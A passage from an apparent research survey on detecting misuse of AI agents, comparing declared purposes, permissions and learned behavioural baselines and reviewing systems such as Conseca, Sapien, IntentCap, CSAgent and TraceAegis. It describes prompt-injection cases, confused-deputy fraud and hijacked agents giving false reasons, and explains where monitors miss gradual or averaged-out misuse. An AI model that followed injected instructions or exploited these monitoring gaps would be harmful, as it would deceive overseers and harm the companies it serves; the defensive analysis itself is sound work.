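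Suppose that a thief uses the agent's credentials to read the bank details of all 2,400 suppliers in one night. At the logged rate, we would expect fewer than one read of bank details in 2,400 calls. The table shows how a detector with only one kind of record would respond, both on an ordinary night and after the owner has declared a one-off check of every supplier's account number.

| Record available | Ordinary night | During the declared check |
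|---|---|---|
| History | Alarm, because the action is very rare | Alarm, for the same reason |
| Permissions | No alarm, because the agent has access | No alarm, for the same reason |
| Purpose | Alarm, because matching does not need the data | No alarm, because the check needs the data |

The history-only detector catches the theft, but it would also raise an alarm over the credit note. If it then learned from the enlarged log, reads of bank details would make up 2,403 of 12,400 calls and their surprise would fall to about 2.4 bits, so a second theft would hardly stand out. The purpose-only detector raises its alarm at the first read, before the volume builds up, but it treats one stray read the same as the theft of the whole file.

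The owner's declaration makes the bulk read legitimate and limits it. The invoice matcher should read each supplier's details once, on the nights the owner named, when the scheduler requests it. A thief using the agent on the same nights would read each supplier's details a second time, which a count could reveal. The agent's own credentials must not allow changes to the registry, or the thief could first declare a bank check to justify the extra reads.

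### What is lost without each record

Without the permission set, a detector could still flag the bulk read, but nobody could work out in advance what someone who stole the credentials might access. The owner would have no list from which to find and withdraw unneeded permissions. An investigator would also struggle to tell whether the accounting system allowed the read by design or because its access control had failed.

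Without the agent's declared purpose, a detector cannot distinguish new work that fits the purpose from work outside it. Reading a credit note and reading bank details would both be permitted and rare, and reading the credit note would wrongly score as more suspicious.

History shows what an agent usually does and how much of it. If a thief copied 20,000 purchase orders in a night, each read would be permitted and of a kind used in matching. Only a comparison with the usual number of reads would expose the theft. A written limit could partly replace that comparison, but setting a sensible limit requires knowing the usual number.

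If the entry names no owner, the detector can still make the same comparisons, but nobody with authority can say whether a mismatch means misuse or a change in the job. The owner is also responsible for keeping the records current. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes access grants that remain available after their original conditions have changed, because nobody renews or narrows them. The invoice matcher's access to bank details is an example. The agent can also change while the grant stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes rechecking old grants when this happens, but it does not measure how often they stop suiting the agent, and it acknowledges that harmless changes could cause unnecessary suspensions. An owner who confirms planned changes in advance can prevent some of these suspensions.

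The owner also answers alerts. In Computer Weekly's proposed scheme, software blocks a request outside the agent's task and sends it to a named sponsor, who can override the block. The sponsor needs enough training to understand the request. This fails when the sponsor is the person misusing the agent, so alerts about the sponsor's own instructions should go to someone else.

Owners can help to distinguish two agents that share a credential. Suppose that a payments agent uses the invoice matcher's key and reads bank details in 4,000 of its own 10,000 calls. The combined log then contains 4,003 such reads in 20,000 calls, and their surprise drops from 11.7 bits to 2.3. The declared purposes do not show whether a particular read is misuse, because one of the two agents needs the data. But if the payments agent's owner confirms that it runs only in the morning, a read of bank details at 2 a.m.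 fits neither agent's job. If neither owner recognises the work, someone else may have the key. Separate keys would be more reliable, because this reasoning fails when the agents' schedules overlap.

### Four security properties

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, provide a way to test whether these records are enough. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, and they require four properties to hold at every step:

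- *Task alignment.* The user's objective is allowed, and the agent's run so far serves it.
- *Action alignment.* The next action serves that objective as well.
- *Source authorisation.* The instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source.
- *Data isolation.* Information moves only between sources and destinations that the permissions connect.

The declared purpose is the main evidence for task alignment and action alignment. In one of the framework's examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes and the assistant queries the user's medical records. Its overall task is still to suggest recipes, and the query is in G because the assistant has permission to make it, but it is outside N because it does not serve that task. If the assistant started browsing flight prices instead, the whole run would have departed from its objective.

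Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, which suggest that comparing an agent's actions with its task is worthwhile. Filtering the agent's tools cut the success rate of attacks by 88 per cent, while marking off outside text or repeating the user's request cut it by at most 28 per cent. These defences prevent attacks rather than detect them, so the figures do not measure how well a detector would perform.

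Source authorisation needs information that none of the three sets contains. The registry can list who may instruct the invoice matcher, but a detector must also work out which piece of text caused an action, which Siu and colleagues call an open problem. The agent can also become a "confused deputy" if a clerk who may not see bank details asks for them and the agent uses its greater privileges to provide them. When the agent acts for a clerk, G should therefore contain only the actions that both the clerk and the agent may perform.

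The framework's formula for combining the properties allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's objective, so that an agent can follow a recipe from a website. But the formula already requires every action to serve the objective, so the condition on sources excludes nothing further. This conflicts with another of the framework's examples, where a recipe page specifies which payment card the assistant should use. That is classed as a violation even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. Similarly, a supplier's invoice could specify which purchase order the invoice matcher should compare it with. Matching is the agent's job, but the supplier should not choose the order, so a detector should check the source separately.

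A detector that checks each action separately against an agent's permissions can miss a breach of data isolation. The invoice matcher may read bank details and add items to the clerks' queue. If it copies account numbers into the queue, clerks who have no right to see them can read them, although both actions are in G. The detector also needs to know where the data came from and where it is going. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the purpose, the destination and the individual data fields before a tool runs.

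None of the four properties requires a history of earlier runs. A history would still help, because Siu and colleagues define judgements about whether an action serves an objective as ideals that real systems can only approximate. When such a judgement is wrong, a volume or sequence of actions that is unusual compared with earlier runs gives a detector separate evidence. The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user. Siu and colleagues found that the attacks documented in 87 papers each violate at least one property, but they do not claim to have proved that the four are sufficient.

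### Misuse that looks legitimate in the log

In the invented procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an attacker uses carefully crafted requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, which makes it a confused deputy. Other agents have come to trust its outputs. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent acts under a trusted identity, and this delays detection. Each entry can be accurate, so an investigator who checks only whether the agent acted and had permission will find nothing wrong.

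How much a stated purpose helps depends on its wording. If the entry said "approve payments due under existing contracts and write to vendors about them", changing a contract would be outside N, and the first change could trigger an alarm. Approving a fraudulent payment might still be in all three sets. Detecting it would then depend on who requested it or where the money went, such as a bank account the company had never paid before. If the entry said only "manage procurement", even changing a contract would be within N.

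The guidance also recommends flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. This would catch an agent that says it will send a routine vendor email and then edits a contract, but not a hijacked agent that gives a false reason consistent with its actions.

### Declared or observed purpose?

Some practitioners would rather ignore declared purposes. In *Runtime Intent Drift*, written for the security vendor Aurva, Mandal argues that manifests, access policies and tool declarations describe what someone intended a program to do when they set it up. These descriptions become outdated, so the proposed detector uses only the behaviour that the program has consistently shown.

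Good evidence shows that declarations can be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 descriptions of agents' tools with the underlying code and found mismatches in 9.93 per cent. In one illustrative example, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the user's searches. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model made the comparisons. A developer's description of a tool is also different from an owner's statement of purpose, but an owner who relies on an inaccurate description may approve a tool without knowing what it does.

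A declared purpose can also be too vague to determine which uses it permits. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) gives the example of a company that collects email addresses for "communication", which could mean billing or marketing. Most users would accept only billing. Observing how the company used the addresses would at least show which of the two it was doing.

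Observation can also find patterns that nobody thought to write down. In Aurva's tests, a detector that examined commands and network addresses separately caught 1 of 16 cases in which familiar elements appeared in a new combination. When it also recorded which elements normally occurred together, it caught all 16. The tests were small and used synthetic data, and Aurva has a product to sell.

Mandal concedes that counting behaviour cannot detect a program that pursues the wrong goal using familiar commands, files and addresses. As a remedy, Mandal proposes a declared scope that software can check, taken from the agent's manifest, but also says that manifests go stale. Aurva has not yet tested this remedy on a valid case. The prototype also produces no result for a program without a history, whereas a declared purpose is available on an agent's first day.

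Both positions depend on someone declaring what behaviour is expected. In Mandal's design, the detector never accepts new kinds of behaviour automatically. A reviewer has to mark each one as an expected change and approve a new version of the baseline, which prevents the detector from learning an attack as normal. The reviewer needs some idea of what the program is for, and the approval is a declaration made after the behaviour has occurred. Observed behaviour is the better guide to what an agent does, and a lasting difference from the declared purpose may mean that the entry is out of date. But observed behaviour cannot establish what the agent should do. If the invoice matcher had read bank details every night for a year, this would look normal in its history, but the owner would still have to decide whether to amend the purpose or withdraw the permission.

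## Can a stated purpose be turned into rules that a machine can check?

A declared purpose such as "match invoices" does not specify which tool calls software should refuse. A person or a model has to translate it into conditions on tools, data and recipients. Database researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem in the 2000s. More recent systems use language models to write the conditions, often separately for each task.

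### Purpose labels in databases

Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems*, put purpose labels on both data and requests. An organisation first arranges its purposes in a tree, with broad ones such as marketing above narrower ones such as email marketing. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. The database grants a request only if the request's own purpose belongs to

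A↓ − P↕

where A↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and P↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them.

Suppose the company with the invoice-matching agent has a purpose called "accounts payable", with "invoice matching" and "payment" below it. The company allows the use of bank details for accounts payable but prohibits it for invoice matching. A↓ contains all three purposes, and P↕ contains invoice matching and accounts payable, so payment is the only allowed purpose. The database would refuse the invoice matcher's request for bank details even though the agent's permissions cover them. It would also refuse a request labelled just "accounts payable", because that could include matching. In Byun and Li's model, a label can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell, so the company could restrict bank details and leave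 suppliers' addresses open.

Establishing the purpose of a request is harder. Byun and Li determine it from the user's role and conditions on the role and the system. This suits the invoice matcher, whose role has one purpose, but not a general assistant, whose purpose changes with every request. In an example from Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), published in *Sapien*, sending money is appropriate when a user asks an agent to refund someone, but theft when the user asks only for a summary of an inbox. A fixed label for the agent would have to allow payments in both tasks or block them in both.

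### A new policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose writing a new policy for every request. Their framework, Conseca, works as follows:

1. The developer decides which information to trust. In the prototype, this includes the user's name, email addresses and the names of files, but not the text of emails, which an attacker could have written.
2. When the user gives the agent a task, a separate language model receives the request, the trusted information and the tools' documentation.
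3. This model writes a policy. For each function of each tool, it sets out whether the agent may call the function, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why.
4. The agent proposes an action, and ordinary code compares it with the policy. No language model takes part in this decision.
5. The code lets the action run if it fits the policy and refuses it otherwise. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else.

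For example, a user called Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send emails from Alice to work addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", but does not let it delete anything. An instruction hidden in one of the emails might hijack the agent, but it never reaches the model that writes the policy. However, this model cannot predict what a task will require when the details are in untrusted data. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the model must write the policy without seeing the request.

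Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks involving files and email, with five trials of each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under one that banned every change, because all the tasks required writing something. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but a single planted email in a synthetic mailbox cannot establish how often such policies stop attacks.

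### Policies with memory, short-lived permissions and rules written in advance

Sapien, whose team includes both of Conseca's designers, also keeps track of the agent's earlier tool calls. Its policies describe permitted sequences of calls and can refer to the results of earlier ones. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list. The software refuses any call that could not come next in a permitted sequence. When a clerk asks the invoice matcher to recheck one invoice, a Sapien policy could limit the order lookup to the order number on that invoice.

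Sapien can also postpone writing part of a policy. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list. The policy-writing model then reads the list and writes rules for the tasks on it. This is much stricter than allowing every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the list can influence the rules. For conditions that code cannot check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, Sapien asks a language model a narrow yes-or-no question.

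Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, focus on where each detail of a call comes from. Their system, IntentCap, grants short-lived permissions called leases. Each field in a lease may take its value from only one of four sources: the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool's definition, or data the agent finds as it works. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF names an attacker's repository instead. The repository field may take its value only from the user's request, so the checker refuses the call. Text from the PDF may still appear in the body of the report. The lease covers one report and expires after use.

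Siu and colleagues left open the problem of working out which text caused an action. IntentCap partly solves it by requiring the repository name to be copied from something the user wrote, without tracing the agent's reasoning. This works for names, addresses and account numbers, but not for a choice that the agent has to make by combining several sources.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which developers prepare the rules before anyone uses the agent. A language model predicts why users might call each function and drafts conditions for each reason. For example, an agent that deletes a file to free up space may delete only old files in temporary folders. If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must name it. When a request arrives, a language model selects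 the matching reasons from the prepared list, and code checks their conditions. All users have the same rules, so developers can review and correct them once for everyone.

### How well the rules work

The table gives the main results for the three systems. AgentBench tests agents that use a command line, and AndroidWorld tests agents that use Android apps. Toolathlon has over 600 tools and longer tasks than AgentDojo.

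| System and test | Attacks that get through | Task completion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien on AgentDojo (97 tasks, 949 attacks, four models) | 4.8–6.8%, assuming a fully hijacked agent | 1–5 fewer tasks than with no policy | 66–144 seconds per task, compared with 12–62 |
| Sapien on Toolathlon (108 tasks, 212 attacks, one model) | 35.4%, on the same assumption | Within 4% of the agent with no policy | 679 seconds per task, compared with 548 |
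| IntentCap on 3,746 security events replayed from four benchmarks | None | Covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate replay; no live tasks | No measurement |
| CSAgent on AgentDojo | 1.97%, down from 47.18% | 35.48% of tasks under attack, down from 53.75% | 48.46% longer |
| CSAgent on AgentBench and AndroidWorld | 0.11% and 1.21% of actions that did not match the request | Drop of less than 5% | Less than 5% longer |

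CSAgent's 1.97 per cent can't be compared directly with Sapien's seemingly worse results on the same benchmark, because the figures measure different things. Gong and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against a working agent, which may resist some attacks by itself. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that could achieve the attacker's goal. On that assumption, an agent with no policy fails every time. A simple list of permitted tools, written for each task, would let through 13.2–17.3 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks and 67.6 per cent of the Toolathlon attacks. Sapien's ability to check arguments and earlier results therefore matters most when the attacker's goal uses the same tools as the task.

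More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien did not prevent depended on meaning, usually in the content that the agent produced. For example, one attack goal was to change a rejected job candidate to a strong hire in an interview summary. The agent is supposed to write that summary in that file with that tool. Similarly, a hijacked invoice matcher could record a match for an invoice with an inflated price. The call would use the right tool and invoice number, so only a fresh comparison of the prices would show that it was wrong.

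Agents protected by CSAgent completed far fewer tasks on AgentDojo. In the tests based on Slack, a workplace messaging service, completion under attack fell from 64.76 to 18.10 per cent. Gong and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to tasks that depend on web pages or emails, which they treated as untrusted. They also ended a task at the first failed check, whereas a real user could have approved the action and let the agent continue. They report that CSAgent stops 99.36 per cent of attacks, a headline figure based on the geometric mean of the attack success rates on three benchmarks, which gives great weight to the lowest rate. An ordinary average would put successful attacks at 1.10 per cent instead of 0.64.

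IntentCap has the cleanest result but the least realistic test, because Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events. No agent had to finish a task under the rules, and no attacker could adapt to them. Their most useful finding is that a variant that treated all four sources as equally trustworthy accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94 per cent). A purpose policy that ignores where a value came from could therefore miss many such events.

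Completion can fall sharply when legitimate tasks take their details from outside material. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, an earlier system that can use a model to revise its rules as tool results arrive. With one model, Progent completed 81.6 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without attacks, compared with 87.8 per cent without a defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks include genuine instructions from third parties, Progent completed 21.7 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent without a defence. ActGov, the paper's own system, completed 60.0 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, but it had an advantage because its rules had been refined on half of the benchmark's attack cases.

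### Refusals as evidence of misuse

Without such a check, an agent can break a policy without producing any error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation. The booking tool accepts any well-formed request, so the cancellation succeeds and the agent may report the task complete. A policy check records the call as an event that an analyst can find, along with the reason it was flagged.

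The reason is more informative than a score from a detector trained on past actions, which can show only how unusual a call is. When Sapien refuses a call, it identifies the argument that failed and the condition it did not meet. CSAgent's log also includes the user's instruction and the values that the code checked, while IntentCap records where the values behind each decision came from. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows the matching rules for individual calls, including ones it allowed. An analyst can use such records to find a rule that was too loose.

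A refusal means only that a call broke a rule, and the rule may be wrong. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused 233 calls in 108 tasks that contained no attacks. At that rate, a company running 1,000 similar tasks a day would have about 2,160 refusals to examine even if nobody attacked it. The agent found an acceptable alternative within one retry after 84 per cent of these refusals. A successful retry doesn't rule out an attack, because a hijacked agent may also return to the user's task after a refusal. The reason for a refusal is a better guide to which cases to examine first. An attempt to pay an account that appears only in an incoming email deserves attention before a hotel booking that failed because the policy had the hotel's name slightly wrong.

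A company can also run the rules without blocking anything. Mistakes in the policy then don't interrupt work, but an analyst learns of a harmful action only after it has happened. This may suit the first few weeks of a deployment, when the owner is still finding out which legitimate actions the policy omits.

Sapien, IntentCap and CSAgent check calls as they pass from the agent to its tools, so they would miss a theft like the Drift one, which bypassed the agent. Byun and Li's labels operate inside the database. If a thief used the invoice matcher's credentials to query the database directly, it could still assign the request to the invoice-matching role and refuse to return bank details.

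### Vague purposes

A policy generator cannot recover a limit that the user never stated. Tiffany and colleagues give the example that Sapien would permit a wide range of actions for the request "handle my inbox". Even "reply to Bob" is ambiguous if the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, one of whom is an attacker. They suggest that a future version could detect the ambiguity and prompt the user to clarify before writing the policy.

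Arbiter, a small open-source firewall for agents' tool calls, shows how much a check can depend on wording. Cyrene Ireland is the only listed author of *arbiter-behavior*, the package that compares an agent's actions with its declared intent. According to *Drift Detection*, a page of the project's documentation, Arbiter looks for keywords in that intent and assigns the session to a tier:

- *Read.* Words such as "read", "search" or "list" allow only reading.
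- *Write.* Words such as "create" or "update" also allow writing.
- *Admin.* Words such as "manage" or "configure" allow every type of operation.
- *Unknown.* If no keyword matches, no anomaly detection runs.

The invoice matcher's declared purpose is precise, with verbs such as "match" and "record", but it contains none of Arbiter's listed keywords. So the firewall would not check the agent's behaviour against its purpose, though it would still enforce its separate rules about which tools the agent may call. The much vaguer "manage supplier invoices" would turn the check on and place the agent in the most permissive tier. Arbiter's *Security Model* slightly contradicts the other page by saying that deletions still raise a flag in admin sessions.

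The owner could add "match" and "record" to the keyword lists, and the documentation encourages such changes. Arbiter would then flag the invoice matcher if it tried to delete something, but not if it read bank details, because every tier allows reading and the tiers do not distinguish between kinds of data. Arbiter also classifies an operation by the tool's name, so it would treat a call to a tool named "read_backup" as a read operation even if the tool deleted files. By default it only logs a mismatch and lets the request proceed, although the security page recommends blocking in production.

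### Errors in generated policies

Even a clear purpose can produce a bad policy, as in Conseca's example for Alice. According to the reason attached to the email rule, the recipient must be one of the work users on the list. But the condition accepts any address that contains "@work.com", so a colleague who is not on the list would pass, as would an outsider at anna@work.com.example.net. The example is only an illustration in a research paper, but Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on expert reviewers to notice when a reason and a condition don't match, and a reviewer who read only the reasons would approve this rule.

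Code makes such errors more consequential because an enforcement layer without judgement will execute defects exactly as written (*NOMOS*, 2026). Tiffany and colleagues found some policies that were too strict and others that were too loose. Some omitted a tool that the agent needed to read information. Others restricted changes to the right GitHub repository but not to the right file. In one case, the model misnamed a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted.

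Generated policies also vary between runs. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The policies had an average similarity of 0.91 in structure but only 0.60 in meaning, where 1 means identical. The same action might therefore be allowed in one run of a task and refused in the next. If refusals suddenly increase, an analyst has to find out whether the agent's behaviour or the policy changed, so the log should include the policy in force at the time.

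Researchers have tried several ways to find or limit these errors:

- *Manual review.* The team behind *Environment Steering* (2026) checked its generated policies by hand. It still warns that some may be too strict, too permissive or missing altogether.
- *Separate testing.* *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests hand-made policies as well as generated ones, which separates mistakes in writing a policy from failures to enforce it.
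- *Automated proof.* In ActGov, a language model drafts rules before deployment and a solver searches for any case in which they would break a stated safety condition. Administrators then review the rules.

The solver can prove that the rules satisfy the conditions someone gave it, but not that those conditions describe the agent's job. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0 per cent under rules developed for AgentDyn. In a separate comparison, where different models wrote rules from the same material, attack success stayed at or below 0.7 per cent, while task completion ranged from 28.3 to 53.3 per cent. In these tests, a poor policy mostly prevented legitimate work. If a company used the same rules for detection, they would raise false alarms about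 that work.

For an agent with one narrow job, it seems better to write the policy once and have the owner review it than to generate a new one for each run. The accounts payable manager can check a single page of rules about invoices. A general assistant would need thousands of policies, too many for anyone to review, so generating them is more practical, with manual review of tasks that could do serious harm.

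### False declarations

These systems are designed to keep an agent to its instructions, on the assumption that the person giving them is honest. Sapien does not check whether a request is harmful. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control the user's selections, and Gong and colleagues treat users' instructions as benign. If a dishonest accounts payable manager declares that the agent's purpose is a one-off check of every supplier's account number, a policy generator will produce rules that let the agent read them all, and the log will show an authorised agent following an approved policy.

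A hijacked agent can give a false reason too, so Arbiter's trust model treats declared intent as only advisory. Byun and Li reduce this risk by relying on the user's role, so a program cannot obtain payment data just by claiming to make payments. Someone who can assign roles could still abuse that power.

A company can make false declarations harder by requiring someone outside the owner's control to approve any change that gives an agent access to more sensitive data. A declaration also creates evidence, because the manager who invents a bank check has put a name, a date and a supposed reason on record. A colleague can then ask to see the results. If the check produced no report and the payment team never requested it, the company has reason to investigate the manager, even though every call the agent made was within policy.

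## How is a baseline learned from an agent's past actions, and how well does it detect misuse?

To learn a baseline, software records the agent's actions, computes features such as the number of calls per minute, and works out what is normal for each feature. It then scores new activity by its distance from normal. A dishonest owner can declare a false purpose but cannot easily change the agent's past actions, so the reads in the accounts payable manager's invented bank check, for example, may still look unusual.

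*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) specifies each of these steps and presents the result as the equivalent of UEBA for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it individually, and it was due to expire on 17 October 2026. It reports no tests, so it illustrates the design choices but gives no evidence that they work.

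### What to record and measure

For each action, Sharif's format records and digitally signs the agent, its environment, the time, a sequence number and the type of event. A payment record also includes the tool's name, the recipient, the amount, how long the call took and whether the system allowed it. Changes to the agent's code or model count as events too.

The record should also show what prompted an action. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that raised false alerts in production because it treated automatic notices from the agent's own software as if a user had typed them. Filtering out these notices cut false alerts by an estimated 80 per cent in the developers' own sessions.

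From the records, software computes the features that make up the baseline. Sharif sets a minimum list, which leaves out two useful ones:

| Feature | In Sharif's minimum baseline? | A change it could reveal in the invoice matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Yes: events per minute, with the average, spread and percentiles | 60 calls a minute instead of 20 |
| Mix of actions | Yes: shares of each event category and the number of different tools in use | A first attempt to make a payment |
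| Order of calls | No: separate detection rules cover sequences | Recording a match before reading the delivery note |
| Data volume | No | One call that returns 2,400 suppliers instead of one |
| Cost per task | Yes: tokens (the units of text a model processes) or computing cost | Extra steps caused by a hidden instruction |
| Recipients | Yes: how concentrated payments are | None, because the agent makes no payments |
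| Schedule | Yes, if the agent has one | Activity at noon instead of at night |

Data volume would have mattered in the Drift thefts, where the intruder exported large datasets. A large export can be a single event, so a count of events per minute might not change. Sharif allows companies to add features, and data volume seems worth adding for any agent that can read a large database.

Sharif suggests measuring the concentration of payments with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each recipient's share. If an agent divides its payments equally among four suppliers, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If it pays everything to one supplier, the index is 1. If a thief replaces one supplier's account with a different account, the agent still pays four recipients equally and the index remains 0.25. A list of accounts the agent has paid before would expose the substitution.

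### Whose history, and how much of it?

A baseline can describe one running instance, all instances of an agent, or the agent's work for each user. An instance may finish before it has a useful history, so Sharif builds baselines for an agent's lasting identity and for its peer group, a set of agents with the same purpose or role. A baseline for each user can be more sensitive. If every clerk asks the invoice matcher for about five rechecks a day, 200 requests from one clerk would stand out in that clerk's history but might go unnoticed in the agent's total of several thousand calls. But each clerk's history is much shorter than the agent's.

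All of these baselines, except the one for a single instance, have to persist between sessions. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current frameworks for deploying agents do not support this, so a company has to store the history elsewhere.

Sharif requires two time windows and recommends 24 hours for the short one and 90 days for the long one. The detector compares new activity with both. The short window adapts quickly, but it would make the invoice matcher look suspicious when invoices pile up on the last day of the month. The long window normally includes about three month-ends, though usually not the previous financial year-end.

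The long window also makes a gradual increase harder to hide. If a thief raises the agent's activity by 2 per cent a day, each day looks much like the one before, but after 90 days the activity is almost six times its original level and about 2.2 times the 90-day average. Sharif therefore treats a large gap between the two baselines as a warning in itself.

### From a deviation to an alarm

Sharif's score for a single event runs from 0, for behaviour identical to the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation seen during the baseline window. It is a weighted combination of four components:

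score = w₁ × rate + w₂ × category mix + w₃ × tool choice + w₄ × peer group

Each company chooses its own weights. Suppose all four are 0.25 and a thief uses the invoice matcher to read 2,400 suppliers' bank details over an eight-hour night, or five a minute. The extra calls might raise the rate component to 0.4. The category is still "tool", which scores 0, and the supplier lookup is an everyday tool, which scores perhaps 0.1. If the peer-group component is also 0, the total is 0.25 × (0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.125, which is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

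Recording reads of bank details separately from reads of addresses could raise the tool component to 1. The total would still be only 0.35, because it averages one extreme value with three ordinary ones. A second alarm on the highest single component would avoid this problem. One strange but harmless night in the past 90 days can also raise the top of the scale, making later misuse look moderate.

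Sharif's example is a shopping agent that produces about eight events a minute and typically pays around $40, nearly always through Stripe. A hidden instruction makes it attempt a burst of $5,000 payments to a new recipient through a different payment system, with 15 events in 30 seconds. The payment system, the recipient, the rate and the unusually high share of payments trigger an alarm. The amount, 125 times the usual, does not contribute to the alarm because the minimum baseline has no field for it. If the attacker had made one $5,000 payment through Stripe, detection would have depended almost entirely on the new recipient.

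Software can also combine weak signals over time. In simulations from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, behavioural detectors for each identity raised far too many alarms on their own. They became precise when the system gave rare signals more weight, added up the signals for each identity and passed them along links between identities. One read of bank details could then add a little to the invoice matcher's running total, and fifty in a night could push the total over the alarm threshold.

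Published error rates depend on what counts as one case. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts whole runs, so blocking a normal run is one false positive however many calls the run contains. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of individual calls, and its errors are independent, about 9 per cent of nine-call runs will contain a false alarm.

### TraceAegis: learning paths and conditions

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a baseline from the order and content of tool calls. Their detector needs each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments, and the detector learns its behaviour in three steps:

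1. *Levels.* The agent first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks which departments suit the patient, then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and normal runs contact them in either order. The algorithm therefore puts those two tools on the same level.
2. *Paths.* It splits each run into short paths through the levels, such as keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics.
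3. *Conditions.* A language model summarises when each path normally occurs. It might conclude that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

When a new run arrives, the detector first checks whether each path has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass the first check and fail the second.

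Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and a procurement agent, both simulated. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs took a new path, for example because a malicious instruction made the agent search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar path but with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging the runs without a baseline.

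They report precision, recall and accuracy but no false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates below are calculated on the assumption that each agent was tested on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which fits the reported figures. Each cell shows the share of abnormal runs detected, then the share of normal runs flagged.

| Agent | Model | With TraceAegis | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% / 3.3% | 77.7% / 5.0% |
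| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% / 7.7% | 77.7% / 2.0% |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% / 36.0% | 76.0% / 52.3% |
| Procurement | DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% / 7.0% | 75.7% / 4.0% |
| Procurement | GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% / 6.0% | 49.0% / 2.3% |
| Procurement | Gemma-3-27B | 71.3% / 21.7% | 34.7% / 0.7% |

The baseline improved detection in every case but usually increased false alarms. It did not make up for a weak model. With Gemma, the smallest of the five models tested, TraceAegis flagged more than a third of the clinic's normal runs.

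In the procurement test, TraceAegis caught all 150 new paths with every model. With DeepSeek-V3 it missed 20 of the 150 familiar paths with wrong content, and with Gemma it missed 86. This suggests that the order of an agent's actions is easier to check than their meaning, but in the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis missed nine new paths and only two familiar ones.

Splitting runs into short paths contributed most to accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic agent, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 42.0 per cent without splitting, but only to 88.8 per cent without the learned conditions. In one case, the unsplit runs led the language model to merge visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single confused rule.

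The researchers also worked with a technology company's internal attack team to test TraceAegis on a production system that looks for software vulnerabilities. They injected the attacks in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public code repository made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. This test is closer to practice than the clinic test, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it, so it's unclear how often the detector would have interrupted ordinary work.

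### LumiMAS: learned detectors against model judges

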